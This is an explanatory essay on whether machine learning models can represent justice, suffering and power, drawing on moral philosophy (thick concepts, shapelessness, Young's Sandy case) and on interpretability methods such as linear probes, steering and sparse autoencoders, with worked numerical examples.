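# Can machine learning represent justice, suffering and power?

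## What would it mean for a machine to represent justice, suffering or power?

In machine learning, programs get their behaviour from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. Banks, employers and public agencies use such programs when deciding who gets loans, jobs and benefits. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, will discuss the rights and wrongs of almost any case. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what produces these answers. If a chatbot calls an eviction unjust, something inside it may track injustice, or it may only have learned which words tend to appear near "eviction".

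In the sense relevant to this dispute, a representation is an internal state of a system that carries information about something and that the system can use to produce its output. Whether a machine could represent justice, suffering or power depends partly on how these machines work and partly on what those words refer to.

### How a model learns, and what it does with text

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To build a program that sorts tenancy disputes into "fair" and "unfair", developers collect disputes that people have already labelled, turn each one into numbers and run it through the function. The parameters start out random, so the first answers are random too. A training procedure then measures the gap between the function's answer and the human label, and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction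 that narrows the gap. After many repetitions the function usually gets the labelled cases right. The more important test is whether it also gets cases right that were not used in training. Nobody writes down a definition of unfairness or chooses which features of the disputes the function relies on.

Language models learn in the same way, except that the labels come from the text itself. *Scaling Embedding Layers in Language Models* (2025) describes the standard method, in which the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. For example, the probability of "the landlord sold" is that of "the",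 times that of "landlord" after "the", times that of "sold" after "the landlord".

A language model uses only lists of numbers, called vectors, between the words that go in and the probabilities that come out. A small model has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and gives each a vector of about 768 numbers, according to *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024). Similar tokens presumably get similar vectors, so the vector for "rent" should be closer to the one for "lease" than to the one for "lettuce". The model may also add a vector that marks the token's place in the sequence. At this stage, the token vector for "bank" is the same in a sentence about a river as in one about a mortgage.

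Context comes in through the layers. Each layer makes two additions to the running vector of every token, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes as an equation. In words:

*vector after the layer = vector before it + attention update + feed-forward update*

Information moves from one token to another only in the attention step. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this process in Pythia-70m, a small six-layer model. For each token, the model computes three shorter vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the token's query with its own key and with the key of every token to its left, and the resulting scores determine how much of each value goes into the update. In "the developer bought the building, so Sandy must leave it", attention can add information about "building"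 to the vector for "it". The feed-forward step then processes each token's vector separately.

After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into one score per vocabulary item and rescales the scores into probabilities. A program then uses these probabilities to draw the next token (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). Anything a language model contains about injustice must therefore be in the parameters, which stay fixed once training ends, or in the running vectors, which the model computes afresh for each text.

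### What "statistical" does and does not imply

Training rewards only good prediction, and moral theory enters only as more text, so the common criticism that this is mere statistical pattern recognition is a fair description of the training. But the finished model may contain more than a tally of which words occur together, because training also rewards keeping track of anything that improves prediction. For a story about an eviction, that could include who owns the flat and who has run out of money. Whether a given model keeps track of such things is an empirical question.

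A model's statistical success does not show that it represents what the text is about. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) distinguishes natural information, statistical encoding and what it calls content-manipulable representation. Tree rings carry natural information about a tree's age, whether or not a mind is involved. A statistical encoding compresses regularities in data, as the vectors in a neural network do. A content-manipulable representation must play a role in the system's processing, and that role must be sensitive to what the representation stands for. A state can have a very strong statistical dependence on some feature of the world without playing such a role, so calling a model statistical does not settle whether it represents what the text is about.

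### Three concepts of different kinds

A normative concept is about how things ought to be, or what counts for or against something. Philosophers call some of these concepts, such as "good", "wrong" and "ought", thin because they evaluate while describing very little. Thick concepts, such as "cruel", "exploited" or "courageous", do both. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that calling an act selfish normally criticises it, but not every bad act is selfish, since the agent must also have put herself ahead of others to some significant degree. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* reports that Bernard Williams, who coined the term in 1985, held that thick concepts are both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world", meaning that they tend to give people reasons to act and that whether they apply depends on how things are.

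Suffering, power and justice are different kinds of concept. Suffering is a state that a subject is either in or not, whatever anyone else thinks, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly lists "painful" with "square" and "gold" as plausibly descriptive terms. Almost everyone thinks suffering is bad, but recognising it is hard because other people have to infer it from words, behaviour and circumstances.

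Power is a relation that can exist without being exercised. A landlord who can end a tenancy at a month's notice has power over the tenant even if he never does so. A complete record of events could leave this power out, because it depends on what the landlord could do. Political philosophers worry most about domination, which is subjection to someone else's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not they use it.

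Justice, at least in the social sense, is a verdict on an arrangement. Two people may agree about who owns what, who suffers and who can evict whom, and still disagree about whether the arrangement is just. Justice is also hard to classify as a thick or thin concept. Kyle, in *Justice, thick versus thin*, recounts Samuel Scheffler's objection to Williams that justice is general, like thin concepts, yet the facts seem to control its use, as they do with thick ones. Williams conceded that justice lies somewhere between the two and added that its content is open to rival conceptions. Kyle is not persuaded, because "right" is equally open to dispute and everyone counts it as thin. Many philosophers now treat the difference between thick and thin as one of degree.

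Some judgements about justice are not open to dispute, however. Elizabeth Anscombe thought that anyone who called it just to punish a man known to be innocent would only be pretending not to understand the word. A machine learning model can learn such settled cases from examples, but where conceptions of justice differ, the labels in its training data will depend on who did the labelling.

### Sandy

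The American political theorist Iris Marion Young built her account of structural injustice around a case to which all three concepts apply, told most fully in her lecture *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003). Sandy, a single mother of two, rents a flat in a run-down building in the central city. A developer buys the building to turn it into condominiums. Sandy already thought the rent was too high, and she takes the chance to look for something closer to her job as a sales clerk in a suburban mall, since she spends more than three hours a day commuting by bus. An agent goes out of his way to help her.

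But the housing near the mall is mostly single-family homes, the few flats there are very expensive, and most of the suburban flats she could afford are on the other side of the city. She decides she must have a car and spends her savings on the down payment. The wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. After two months of searching, with the eviction date close, she settles for a one-bedroom flat forty-five minutes' drive from work, where the children will share the bedroom and she will sleep in the living room. Then she learns that she must deposit three months' rent, as landlords typically require. She can't pay it because she spent her savings on the car, and she faces homelessness.

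Young used the case again in *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011 after her death. *State-Mediated Structural Injustice* (Blog of the APA, 2025) stresses that everyone Sandy dealt with obeyed the law and treated her decently. Young calls the outcome an injustice because it is neither Sandy's fault nor bad luck like a lightning strike. A city with a healthy market economy and no large non-profit investment in housing will predictably run short of decent, cheap flats. The outcome has a social cause, even though no one person or small group brought it about.

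Her definition in the 2011 book covers more than Sandy's case. Structural injustice exists when social processes put large groups under a systematic threat of domination, or of losing what they need to develop and use their abilities, while the same processes enable others to dominate or to have a wide range of opportunities. In his chapter of Browne and McKeown's *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024), Jonathan Wolff welcomes the word "threat" because it means that people can suffer structural injustice before they are harmed. He doubts that others must always gain. If someone did profit from Sandy's loss, that person would obviously owe her something, and her case would no longer pose the puzzle of an injustice without a culprit.

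Wolff also splits the diagnosis into steps: there is a social structure, the structure has led to harm, and the harm is unjust. The last step does not follow from the others. For example, when millions of shoppers move online, many shops lose business without anyone intending it, and people will dispute whether the shopkeepers have suffered an injustice.

Other philosophers agree that Sandy suffers an injustice but dispute Young's account of why. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) summarises Maeve McKeown's argument that homelessness is an avoidable structural injustice, because rich states could end it and do not. McKeown holds that powerful agents bear moral responsibility for it, and that Young's emphasis on ordinary, blameless conduct obscures this. Mathias Risse (2011), reviewing Young's *Responsibility for Justice*, could not see which of her concerns, including housing,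 John Rawls's older theory of justice failed to cover.

### What a system would have to notice

Young's story contains almost no words for feelings, apart from Sandy being "shocked" at the rents. To recognize the suffering, a system would have to infer from a fold-out bed, a long commute and an approaching eviction date what living with them is like for Sandy and for the two children, whose state of mind the story never mentions. It would also have to avoid inferring constant distress. Young says that the family lacks a basic element of well-being, and a person can lack that without being in distress at every moment.

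Power is harder to find in the story because nobody abuses it. It lies in what people's positions allow them to do. The owner can sell the building without consulting the tenants, and a landlord can turn away anyone who doesn't have the deposit. Young notes that the owner of an apartment complex and the head of a zoning board hold more powerful positions than Sandy, though they too act under constraints. A system that looked for threats, insults or broken promises would miss this power, because the agent is courteous and the sale is lawful.

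To see the injustice, a system would have to represent that Sandy's trouble is typical, that it was predictable, and that a city could arrange its housing differently. Tang, London and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* that research on fair algorithms tends to discard this kind of information. It concentrates on attributes of individuals, such as race and sex, while structural injustice works through conditions that everyone in a place shares, such as school funding or access to hospitals. Adult, a standard dataset for testing fairness methods, contains no addresses. A similar record for Sandy might include her sex, race, job and income, but it would omit the two-year queue for the subsidy and the scarcity of flats near the mall. Without those facts, the natural conclusion is that she spent her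 savings unwisely.

### Five claims

People who say that a machine "recognises" injustice may be making any of five claims, which grow stronger down the list.

1. The system sorts cases correctly: it labels Sandy's case unjust, and other cases as competent judges would.
2. It carries the information inside: some internal state varies with whether a case is unjust.
3. It uses the information: its answer depends on that state.
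4. It means by "unjust" what people mean.
5. It understands why injustice matters.

Correct sorting is weak evidence of what goes on inside a system. A system that separates just cases from unjust ones must differ internally between the two, if only at the output. But the difference may track something that merely accompanied injustice in the test, such as the word "eviction" or a plaintive tone. Or the test cases may have been in the training text, so that the score reflects memorisation. Branford and Kraft raise both worries about benchmarks, the standard test sets used to rank models. They cite Bean and colleagues, who reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that more than half relied on a contested definition of what they were meant to measure, or had no definition at all.

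Suppose a researcher trains a simple classifier, called a linear probe, that can pick out the unjust cases from the model's internal vectors alone. The information is then available to the researcher, but the model may not use it, just as a tree's rings record its age without the tree using them. *Use and usability* (2026) draws this distinction between potential and actual use. It gives an example from Montero and colleagues, who found that keeping the features of an input separate in a network's internal states was not enough for the network to handle new combinations of those features well. Evidence of use has to come from intervention, which means altering the internal state and checking whether the model's answer changes as a result.

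Knowing that a system uses an internal state does not settle what the state is about. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's criteria, which require that a state carry information about a property, that the system use this information for its task, and that the state could in principle get the property wrong. The paper drops the condition about error, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still bring success at a particular task. But cases of error help show why it is hard to say what a state is about. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) imagines a network with an internal state that records whether two faces show the same expression. If the network treats two different expressions as the same and therefore answers wrongly, it is natural to say that the state misrepresents them, because the task fixes what the state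 is supposed to track.

Nothing settles so clearly whether a model's internal state represents injustice. Suppose an internal state responds when poor people lose their homes and pushes the model towards the word "unjust", but does not respond when a corrupt official seizes a wealthy family's house. We could say that it represents injustice and got this case wrong, or that it represents poor people losing their homes and got the case right. An intervention on the original cases would have the same result under either reading. Making one reading more plausible takes many unusual cases on which the two differ.

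A speaker can also use a word with its ordinary meaning and not care about what it refers to. In Plato's *Republic*, Thrasymachus speaks of justice with contempt, as something weaker than injustice, and Kyle points out that he is not misusing the word. Whether Thrasymachus understands why justice matters and rejects it, or fails to understand, depends on one's theory of moral understanding.

A well-known argument by John McDowell suggests that the gap between the weakest claim and the strongest is smaller than it looks here. He argued that an outsider who did not grasp the evaluative point of a word like "chaste" could not tell which new cases insiders would apply it to. Williams agreed, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, and thought that an anthropologist would at least have to grasp that point in imagination. If they are right, a system that keeps correctly identifying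 cruelty or exploitation in cases unlike any in its training gives some evidence that it has grasped the point of those words. But McDowell was thinking of a human outsider, and his premise may not hold for a machine trained on a large share of what insiders have written.

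## Can a moral concept be learned from examples?

McDowell's outsider knows which acts the insiders have called cruel and has to predict whether they would call the next one cruel. A machine learning model trained on labelled cases has much the same task. McDowell expected the outsider to fail, for a reason he gave in "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981) and that philosophers now discuss as the "shapelessness" of evaluative concepts.

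### What cruel acts have in common

McDowell accepted that evaluative facts depend on other facts, a relation philosophers call supervenience. If one act is cruel and another is not, the two must also differ in some other respect, such as what the agent did, to whom, or why. But he denied that this implies all cruel acts share some feature that we could describe without "cruel" or any other evaluative word. However many cruel acts we listed in neutral terms, we might still find no neutral description that fits those acts and no others. Somebody who did not understand "cruel" could not then continue the list.

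Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* collects persuasive examples for the view that moral concepts can't be defined in non-evaluative terms. Margaret Little observes that kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, but a painful spinal tap is not. Defining cruelty as "causing pain" would include the spinal tap. "Knowingly causing pain" would still include it, and would also exclude the forgotten invitation. "Causing needless pain" works better, but deciding whether pain is needless requires an evaluation of what is worth the pain.

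Simon Kirchin gives the example of a child who badly wants some chocolate. Refusing to share it with her might be cruel, but it might be kind if the aim is to protect her teeth. If someone has just hurt her feelings, sharing may be kinder. Further facts could keep changing the verdict indefinitely, so Kirchin suggests that the concept of kindness may "outrun" any non-ethical description of kind acts. Debbie Roberts concludes that outsiders cannot copy insiders' use of the word, because there is no neutral classification for them to detect.

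McDowell was arguing against non-cognitivists. Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* that they split a thick concept into a neutral description and an attitude towards whatever fits it. If no neutral description picks out the cruel acts, non-cognitivists have nothing to attach the attitude to. Väyrynen points out that McDowell claimed only to remove a prejudice, not to show that there is no such description. The boldest conclusion anyone has openly defended, according to Väyrynen, is that for all we know evaluative concepts are shapeless, meaning that no neutral description picks out what they apply to.

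Väyrynen also separates two theses. The first is that understanding the word "cruel" does not supply a neutral description of cruel acts. The second is that no such description exists, even for someone who has answered every moral question correctly. Only the second is a problem for machine learning, because a model does not have to get its pattern from the meaning of the word.

### The argument from finite learning

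Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that people do learn moral concepts from a limited number of cases. Learners then judge new cases with a fair amount of agreement, so the cases must have something in common for them to pick up. Moral judgement also responds to descriptive information. If we hear that someone broke a promise, we think the act wrong, but we change our minds when we learn that breaking it saved a life, and change them back when we learn that many more people died because of it.

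Their second argument is that a word applies to some things and not to others because of how those things are, so there must be some way that right acts are and wrong acts are not. In *Shapelessness and predication*, Tsu finds this unconvincing and concludes that shapelessness remains a live option. The argument does seem too weak to rule it out, since "being one of the acts on this endless list" is also a way for an act to be. But such a list wouldn't help a learner, who needs something that carries over from the acts she has seen to those she has not.

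The main opponent was Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, particularists hold that moral judgement does not depend on a supply of moral principles, which are at best crutches. Dancy's reply, *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), was published before the challenge it answered. He granted for the sake of argument that we acquire moral concepts from instances, but rejected the inference that the instances must resemble one another in ways that only a believer in principles can allow.

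The premise about finite learning is hard to deny, but it leaves out a lot. Children get reasons, corrections and stories along with their examples, and they know from experience what it is like to be hurt. McDowell thought that even continuing a series of numbers depends on inclinations people acquire while being taught. Cruel acts may therefore have nothing in common for a child except her horror at them. Even so, if she is horrified to hear of a new cruelty but not of a spinal tap, the two descriptions must differ in some way that her brain can detect, however complicated the difference.

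This supports most of what Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue. Brains and trained networks are both finite, so if either takes in neutral descriptions and gives verdicts on new cases, it contains a finite procedure for getting from one to the other. That procedure is a pattern, even if nobody can write it down. It may not be the right pattern, though. Väyrynen notes that the insiders can be wrong about what is cruel, and a learner who copies them perfectly will make the same mistakes.

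Dancy can accept all this, because a learner can exploit a pattern even if no one could state it as a principle. In his reply to McDowell, Väyrynen argues that "horse", "red" and "painful" are shapeless too, in that nobody can define them in independent terms, and that shapelessness therefore has little to do with values. Programs learn to recognise horses in photographs from the brightness and colour of pixels alone, although no one can say in terms of pixels what all pictures of horses share. A concept can therefore lack such a definition and still be learned from examples.

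### A feature that changes sides

Dancy's favourite evidence against principles is that a feature can count one way in one case and differently in another. Nate Jackson's *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases* (2016) recounts two of Dancy's examples. A father hurts his daughter while taking a pin out of her heel, but the pain does not count against what he does because there is no painless way to do it. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but not if the lender stole it.

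Pleasure can go further and reverse its effect. It normally counts in favour of an act, but if someone enjoys tormenting a cat, the enjoyment makes matters worse. Let *p* be 1 if the act gives the agent pleasure and 0 if not, and let *c* be 1 if the act is cruel and 0 if not. A simple formula for what the pleasure contributes is

*value = p − 2pc*

The formula leaves out the badness of the cruelty itself. Subtracting a further amount for that whenever *c* is 1 would not affect the argument below.

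| Act | *p* | *c* | Value | Closest weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pleasure, not cruel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Pleasure, not cruel | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| No pleasure, cruel | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Pleasure, cruel | 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |

Suppose we try to get these values from a weighted sum, *a + bp + dc*, where *a*, *b* and *d* are fixed numbers. The act with neither feature has value 0, so *a* must be 0. The harmless pleasure has value 1, so *b* must be 1. The joyless cruelty has value 0, so *d* must be 0. The sum for the cruel pleasure is then 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, but its value is −1. No other weights fit all four cases, because a weighted sum gives pleasure the same effect everywhere, and here pleasure has to raise the value of an act that isn't cruel and lower the value of one that is. The weighted sum with the smallest total squared error is 0.5 − *c*, which gives pleasure no weight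 and is off by 0.5 in every case.

Adding the product *pc*, which statisticians call an interaction term, fixes this. The product equals 1 only when both features are present, and giving it a weight of −2 makes the formula fit all four cases. A neural network does not need a programmer to supply the product. One internal unit that computes *p + c − 1*, and outputs 0 when the result is negative, will be active only for the cruel pleasure. The network can then subtract twice the unit's output from *p*. Training can find these weights from examples.

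A learner can still master a concept when the same feature counts for it in one case and against it in another, provided the features don't interact in too many ways. Twenty yes-or-no features form 190 pairs, and a model could plausibly learn a weight for each pair. But if every combination of the twenty could matter in its own way, the model would need 2²⁰ weights, more than a million, or one for every possible case. Examples would then teach it nothing about cases it had not seen. Moral concepts can't be that irregular, or children could never learn them either. I think the argument from finite learning therefore rules out unlimited irregularity but leaves room for concepts that have no short definition.

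A follower of McDowell will fairly object that the example takes *c* as given, when "cruel" is the concept in dispute. The formula shows how cruelty could change the significance of pleasure for a learner who can already recognize cruelty. To recognize it from kicks, jokes and missing invitations, a model would have to build *c* from many further interactions, and we can't determine by arithmetic whether those are regular enough to learn.

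Principlists object that the same formula equals *p(1 − c) − pc*, in which harmless pleasure always counts for an act and cruel pleasure always counts against it. Written this way, the formula expresses two principles, and neither kind of pleasure counts for some acts and against others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the particularist's answer to such objections, that even where a principle agrees with the right verdict, the particular features of the act are what make the verdict right. That may be so, but it concerns why acts are right or wrong, and a learner would give the same verdicts with either version of the formula.

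### Churchland's brains and Guarini's networks

Paul Churchland thought that people acquire moral concepts in roughly the way a neural network learns. In *Toward a Cognitive Neurobiology of the Moral Virtues* (1998), he set out to reconstruct moral cognition with neural-network models. On his view, the connections between neurons turn one pattern of activity into another, so a person comes to see that a situation is unfair much as she sees that a face is happy. When people argue about abortion, each side tries to get the other to see the early fetus as similar to a clear case, either a mindless clutch of cells or a defenceless person.

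Churchland mostly offers evidence against rules. He points out in a later essay, *Rules*, that an adult chimpanzee will take back food that a juvenile has stolen from an infant and return it to the infant, although chimpanzees have no language for stating rules. He describes his Aunt Betty, who lost all use of language after a stroke but still comforted crying children and shared out the pastries fairly. He adds that no list of instructions, however long, would turn a novice into a good basketball player.

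This makes a decent case that people seldom consult rules when they act well, but it does not show that no rules describe what they do. It also does not show that moral skill can develop without language, since Aunt Betty had spent a lifetime talking about right and wrong before her stroke. The chimpanzee's behaviour does not amount to a concept of justice that could apply to a housing market.

Dancy suggested in his 1999 reply that artificial neural networks might learn right from wrong without moral principles. The philosopher Marcello Guarini tested this suggestion in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (2006), using simulations with small networks and cases of killing and letting die. He concluded that a network might well classify cases in a nontrivial way without principles, but that reclassifying them, or revising earlier verdicts, was more of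 a problem.

A later network of Guarini's, the Moral Case Classifier, classifies acts as permissible or impermissible. The agents are always Jack and Jill, and one of them either kills the other or allows the other to die. The network has eight input units, 24 internal units and a single output, which should be 1 for permissible and −1 for impermissible. It receives a case phrase by phrase, for example "Jill", "kills", "Jack", "in self-defence". After each phrase it copies its internal state into a further 24 units, which feed into the next step, so the final state reflects the whole case. In the simulations he describes in most detail, Guarini used 59 cases for training and 267 for testing. Some networks that could not learn from verdicts on whole cases learned once he gave them a verdict after each phrase.

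In *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, Guarini (2013) describes a case in which Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden, and so avoids nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. He meant the case to resemble abortion after rape, as an opponent of abortion sees it, and trained the network to classify it as impermissible. The network did, but Guarini found that the network's internal state for the case was closer to the average for the permissible cases than to the average for the impermissible ones, using a distance that allows for how widely each group is spread.

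Guarini compares this to how some readers respond to Judith Jarvis Thomson's argument about abortion. Thomson imagines that you wake up connected to a violinist who will die if you unplug yourself. Some readers start out believing that you may unplug yourself but that abortion after rape is wrong, then come to see the two cases as alike and change their minds. The network represents the similarity internally as a by-product of learning to classify, but it has no process that could detect the similarity or act on it. Guarini says that it also cannot give a reason for its verdict. He suggests that a second system could work on the internal states of the first, though he had not built one.

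He also came to doubt that his networks supported Dancy. He thought contributory standards best described their behaviour. Under such a standard, a feature such as killing always counts against an act, but its weight can vary from case to case and other features can outweigh it. Pleasure in the formula above would break such a standard. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* he emphasised standards that are "surveyable", meaning limited in length and complexity. A network can therefore learn without being given principles and still behave in a way that fairly simple principles describe.

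None of this tests whether cruelty or wrongness is shapeless, because Guarini had already supplied much of the moral description. The later network works with six motives and eight consequences, and its phrases include defending "the innocent", which contains a moral judgment. The network never has to identify who is innocent, and it has no information about anything the phrases leave out.

### Practical wisdom and particulars

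In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons are willing to suppose that a system trained on many praiseworthy decisions could meet our expectations in new circumstances. They compare such a system to a nice teenager, drawing on Rosalind Hursthouse, who asked what morally mature adults have that nice adolescents lack. The answer is what Aristotle called *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, the ability to see what to do in a particular situation, including when to break a rule. Groff and Symons argue that a machine could not have it, because exercising it does not depend on following rules or generalising from past cases.

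Most of Groff and Symons's examples are conflicts between values. In one, you have promised to water a colleague's geraniums, but a band you have wanted to hear all your life is playing far away. At least some of us would forgive you for breaking the promise, while a teenager insists that a promise is a promise. In another, Gauguin left his family to paint in Tahiti, and people who excuse him might not have excused a bad painter. Groff and Symons doubt that training could teach a system to rank such considerations. If it learned respect for persons from one set of examples and fairness from another, it would seem to need a third set to decide between them, and that set might conflict with something else. They mention Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from 2022 with 19 rules, which could not decide between its rules when they conflicted.

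The regress arises only if each value is taught separately. Developers can instead train a model on overall verdicts in cases where values conflict, and the model can learn how much each value matters in different circumstances. The interaction term is a small example, because it makes the weight of pleasure depend on whether the act is cruel, without a third formula to decide between them. This shows that conflict between values is no barrier in principle, though it does not show that any model ranks values well.

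Groff and Symons's other argument is harder to assess. They say that phronesis by definition does not reduce to regular sequences, and that the trouble with a rule for wisdom is not that it would be too long or complex. If they mean that nobody can state a rule, the argument does not count against neural networks. If they mean that no regularity of any kind connects circumstances with wise decisions, I don't see how experience could make anyone wiser, or why two wise people should agree. They acknowledge that their conclusion will not persuade Kantians or utilitarians, who see no need to distinguish the teenager from the sage.

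The writer David Weinberger, by contrast, argues in a 2024 essay in the journal *Philosophies* that machine learning may teach us to respect particulars. A traditional generalisation about house prices uses a few factors, such as the number of bedrooms, while a machine learning model can use hundreds, including the distance to a coffee shop, and the relations between them. Weinberger connects this with the ethics of care, a feminist tradition that starts from relationships and their details instead of universal principles. For example, when five old friends split a restaurant bill, it matters that one is short of money but proud, and that another is a billionaire.

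Weinberger and the two Aristotelians describe different aspects of one process. A model can use a great many details, but only because they recur in regular ways across its examples. As Weinberger himself says, a model that merely memorised its examples would be useless on a new house. He also says that machine learning "does not care about anything". His claim is about how the technology may affect the way people think about morality, and the likeness between a house-price model and a considerate friend is no evidence that the model has a moral concept.

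### Learning the pattern and seeing the reason

The arguments about finite learning and interaction terms, Roberts's outsider and Guarini's classification results all concern whether a system could learn to sort cases as competent judges do. None of these rules that out. Groff and Symons's doubts about ranking values concern the same question. But their contrast between habit and wisdom also concerns whether an agent is just, because for Aristotle people can do what is just by luck or for an ulterior motive, without being just. Two agents could therefore give the same verdict in every case even if only one of them were just.

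McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, separate the two issues. Tin openers are physical objects, but they don't form a category in physics. Reasons might likewise be descriptive facts that don't form a category in descriptive terms. McNaughton and Rawling call this the pattern problem. They hold that even if someone solved it and found the description that all cruel acts share, it would be a further, non-descriptive fact that an act's fitting the description is a reason not to do it. Ward, in *Defending Ethical Naturalism*, finds a similar division in Churchland's work, between explaining how people acquire their ethical beliefs and explaining why some values are better than others.

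Even a philosopher who rejects irreducibly normative facts can agree that a network trained on a slaveholder's verdicts would learn a pattern, and that successful training would be no reason to accept those verdicts. Philosophers separately dispute whether a system also needs feelings or a stake in the outcome to understand a reason for accepting a moral verdict.

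## What do researchers find inside language models that read about moral matters?

Guarini's network had 24 internal units, few enough for him to compare their values from case to case. A language model computes thousands of numbers for each token at every layer, and each number tends to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore usually look for a direction, meaning a line in the space of these numbers along which a concept appears to vary. *AdaptiveK* (2025) lists studies that report directions for concepts including sentiment, truthfulness and political ideology.

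### Finding a direction

Suppose a model's vectors had only two numbers, so that we could plot each text as a point. We run four short texts through the model. Two describe unfair treatment and get the vectors (4, 6) and (6, 4). The other two do not, and get (1, 2) and (3, 0).

The simplest way to find a direction is to take the difference of means. The unfair texts average (5, 5) and the ordinary texts average (2, 1), so the difference is (3, 4), an arrow 5 units long. Dividing by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 and points from the ordinary texts towards the unfair ones.

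To score a text, we multiply its first number by 0.6 and its second by 0.8, then add the results. The unfair texts score 7.2 and 6.8, and the others score 2.2 and 1.8. A new text at (4, 3) would score 4.8, just above the halfway point of 4.5 between the two groups, so we would count it as unfair. Researchers often summarise such scores by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. The AUC is 1 for our four texts, and guessing would give 0.5.

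A linear probe scores texts in the same way and turns each score into a probability that the text is unfair, but it learns its weights from the labels. The learned weights also form a direction, which usually differs somewhat from the difference of means because the probe can give less weight to a number that varies a lot among texts of the same kind.

The cosine of two directions measures how similar they are. If each direction is written as a vector of length 1, the cosine is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For example, the cosine of (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6.

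To find out whether the model uses a direction, researchers have to intervene. They can remove the direction from the model's vectors and measure how its performance changes, a method that *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) attributes to Elazar and colleagues. They can also add some of the direction, which is called steering. If we add four steps of (0.6, 0.8) to the ordinary text at (1, 2), it moves to (3.4, 5.2) and its score rises from 2.2 to 6.2. The later layers then work with the altered vector. Any large enough change to the vector will alter the model's answer, so a careful experimenter also tries adding random vectors of the same length.

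All these methods require a person to choose the concept first, but a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each of the model's vectors as a sum of features, each with its own direction, while keeping only a few features active at once. Suppose it has three features, pointing along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the vector (3, 4) from three units of the first and four of the second, but five units of the third give the same vector with only one feature active. Real sparse autoencoders have many more features than the vector has numbers. A person then has to work out what each feature responds to, usually by reading the texts that activate it most.

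### The word "unfair" and unfairness

Now suppose every text about unfair treatment in our sample contains the word "unfair", and no other text does. Let the first number in each vector be 2 if the word appears and 0 if not, and let the second be 1 if someone is treated unfairly and 0 if not. The difference of means is (2, 1), or roughly (0.89, 0.45) when scaled to length 1. This direction separates the sample perfectly, but an account of Sandy's search for a flat that never uses the word scores 0.45, while a teenager's complaint that a sensible bedtime is "unfair" scores 1.79.

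Testing the direction on texts like these would expose the mistake, but even that test can miss a milder version of the problem. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows this with a short argument. Let *T* be 1 if the treatment is unfair and *N* be 1 if the word "unfair" appears. One probe's score is *T*, and another's is *T* + 0.5*N*.

| Text | *T* | *N* | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
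| A tenant calls an illegal eviction "unfair" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Sandy's story, told without the word | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A teenager calls a sensible bedtime "unfair" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A bus timetable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both probes rank the two unfair cases above the other two, so both have an AUC of 1. Only the second probe's score rises when someone adds the word "unfair" to a text without changing the facts, so a researcher has to make such an edit to tell the probes apart.

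Klein tested probes on two language models. Some were meant to detect whether a restaurant reviewer liked the service, and were trained on a sample in which opinions of the food and the service agreed 90% of the time. Several of these probes were almost equally accurate, but on one model, Qwen2.5-7B, changing only what a review said about the food shifted their "service" scores by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service. When only the person's gender changed, the scores of probes meant to distinguish surgeons' biographies from nurses' shifted by 9% to 42% of the gap between the two professions.

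These shifts mostly disappeared when Klein trained the probes on samples in which the two attributes were unrelated, although some remained in the restaurant reviews. The choice of training examples had therefore caused most of the problem. Even writing in the first person, which is not naturally connected to liking a product, affected the probes' scores when the training sample linked the two.

*Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that directions from trained classifiers (probes) often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that predict a concept but aren't necessary to it. A probe can also succeed by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* describes a check for this, called a control task, in which researchers give words random labels. If the probe learns the random labels as well as the real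 ones, its accuracy is little evidence that the model represents the concept.

According to *AdaptiveK*, Tigges and colleagues found in 2023 that a single direction controls whether a model's output is positive or negative. Because stories about wrongdoing tend to be unpleasant, a direction that seems to represent cruelty could be mostly this same direction.

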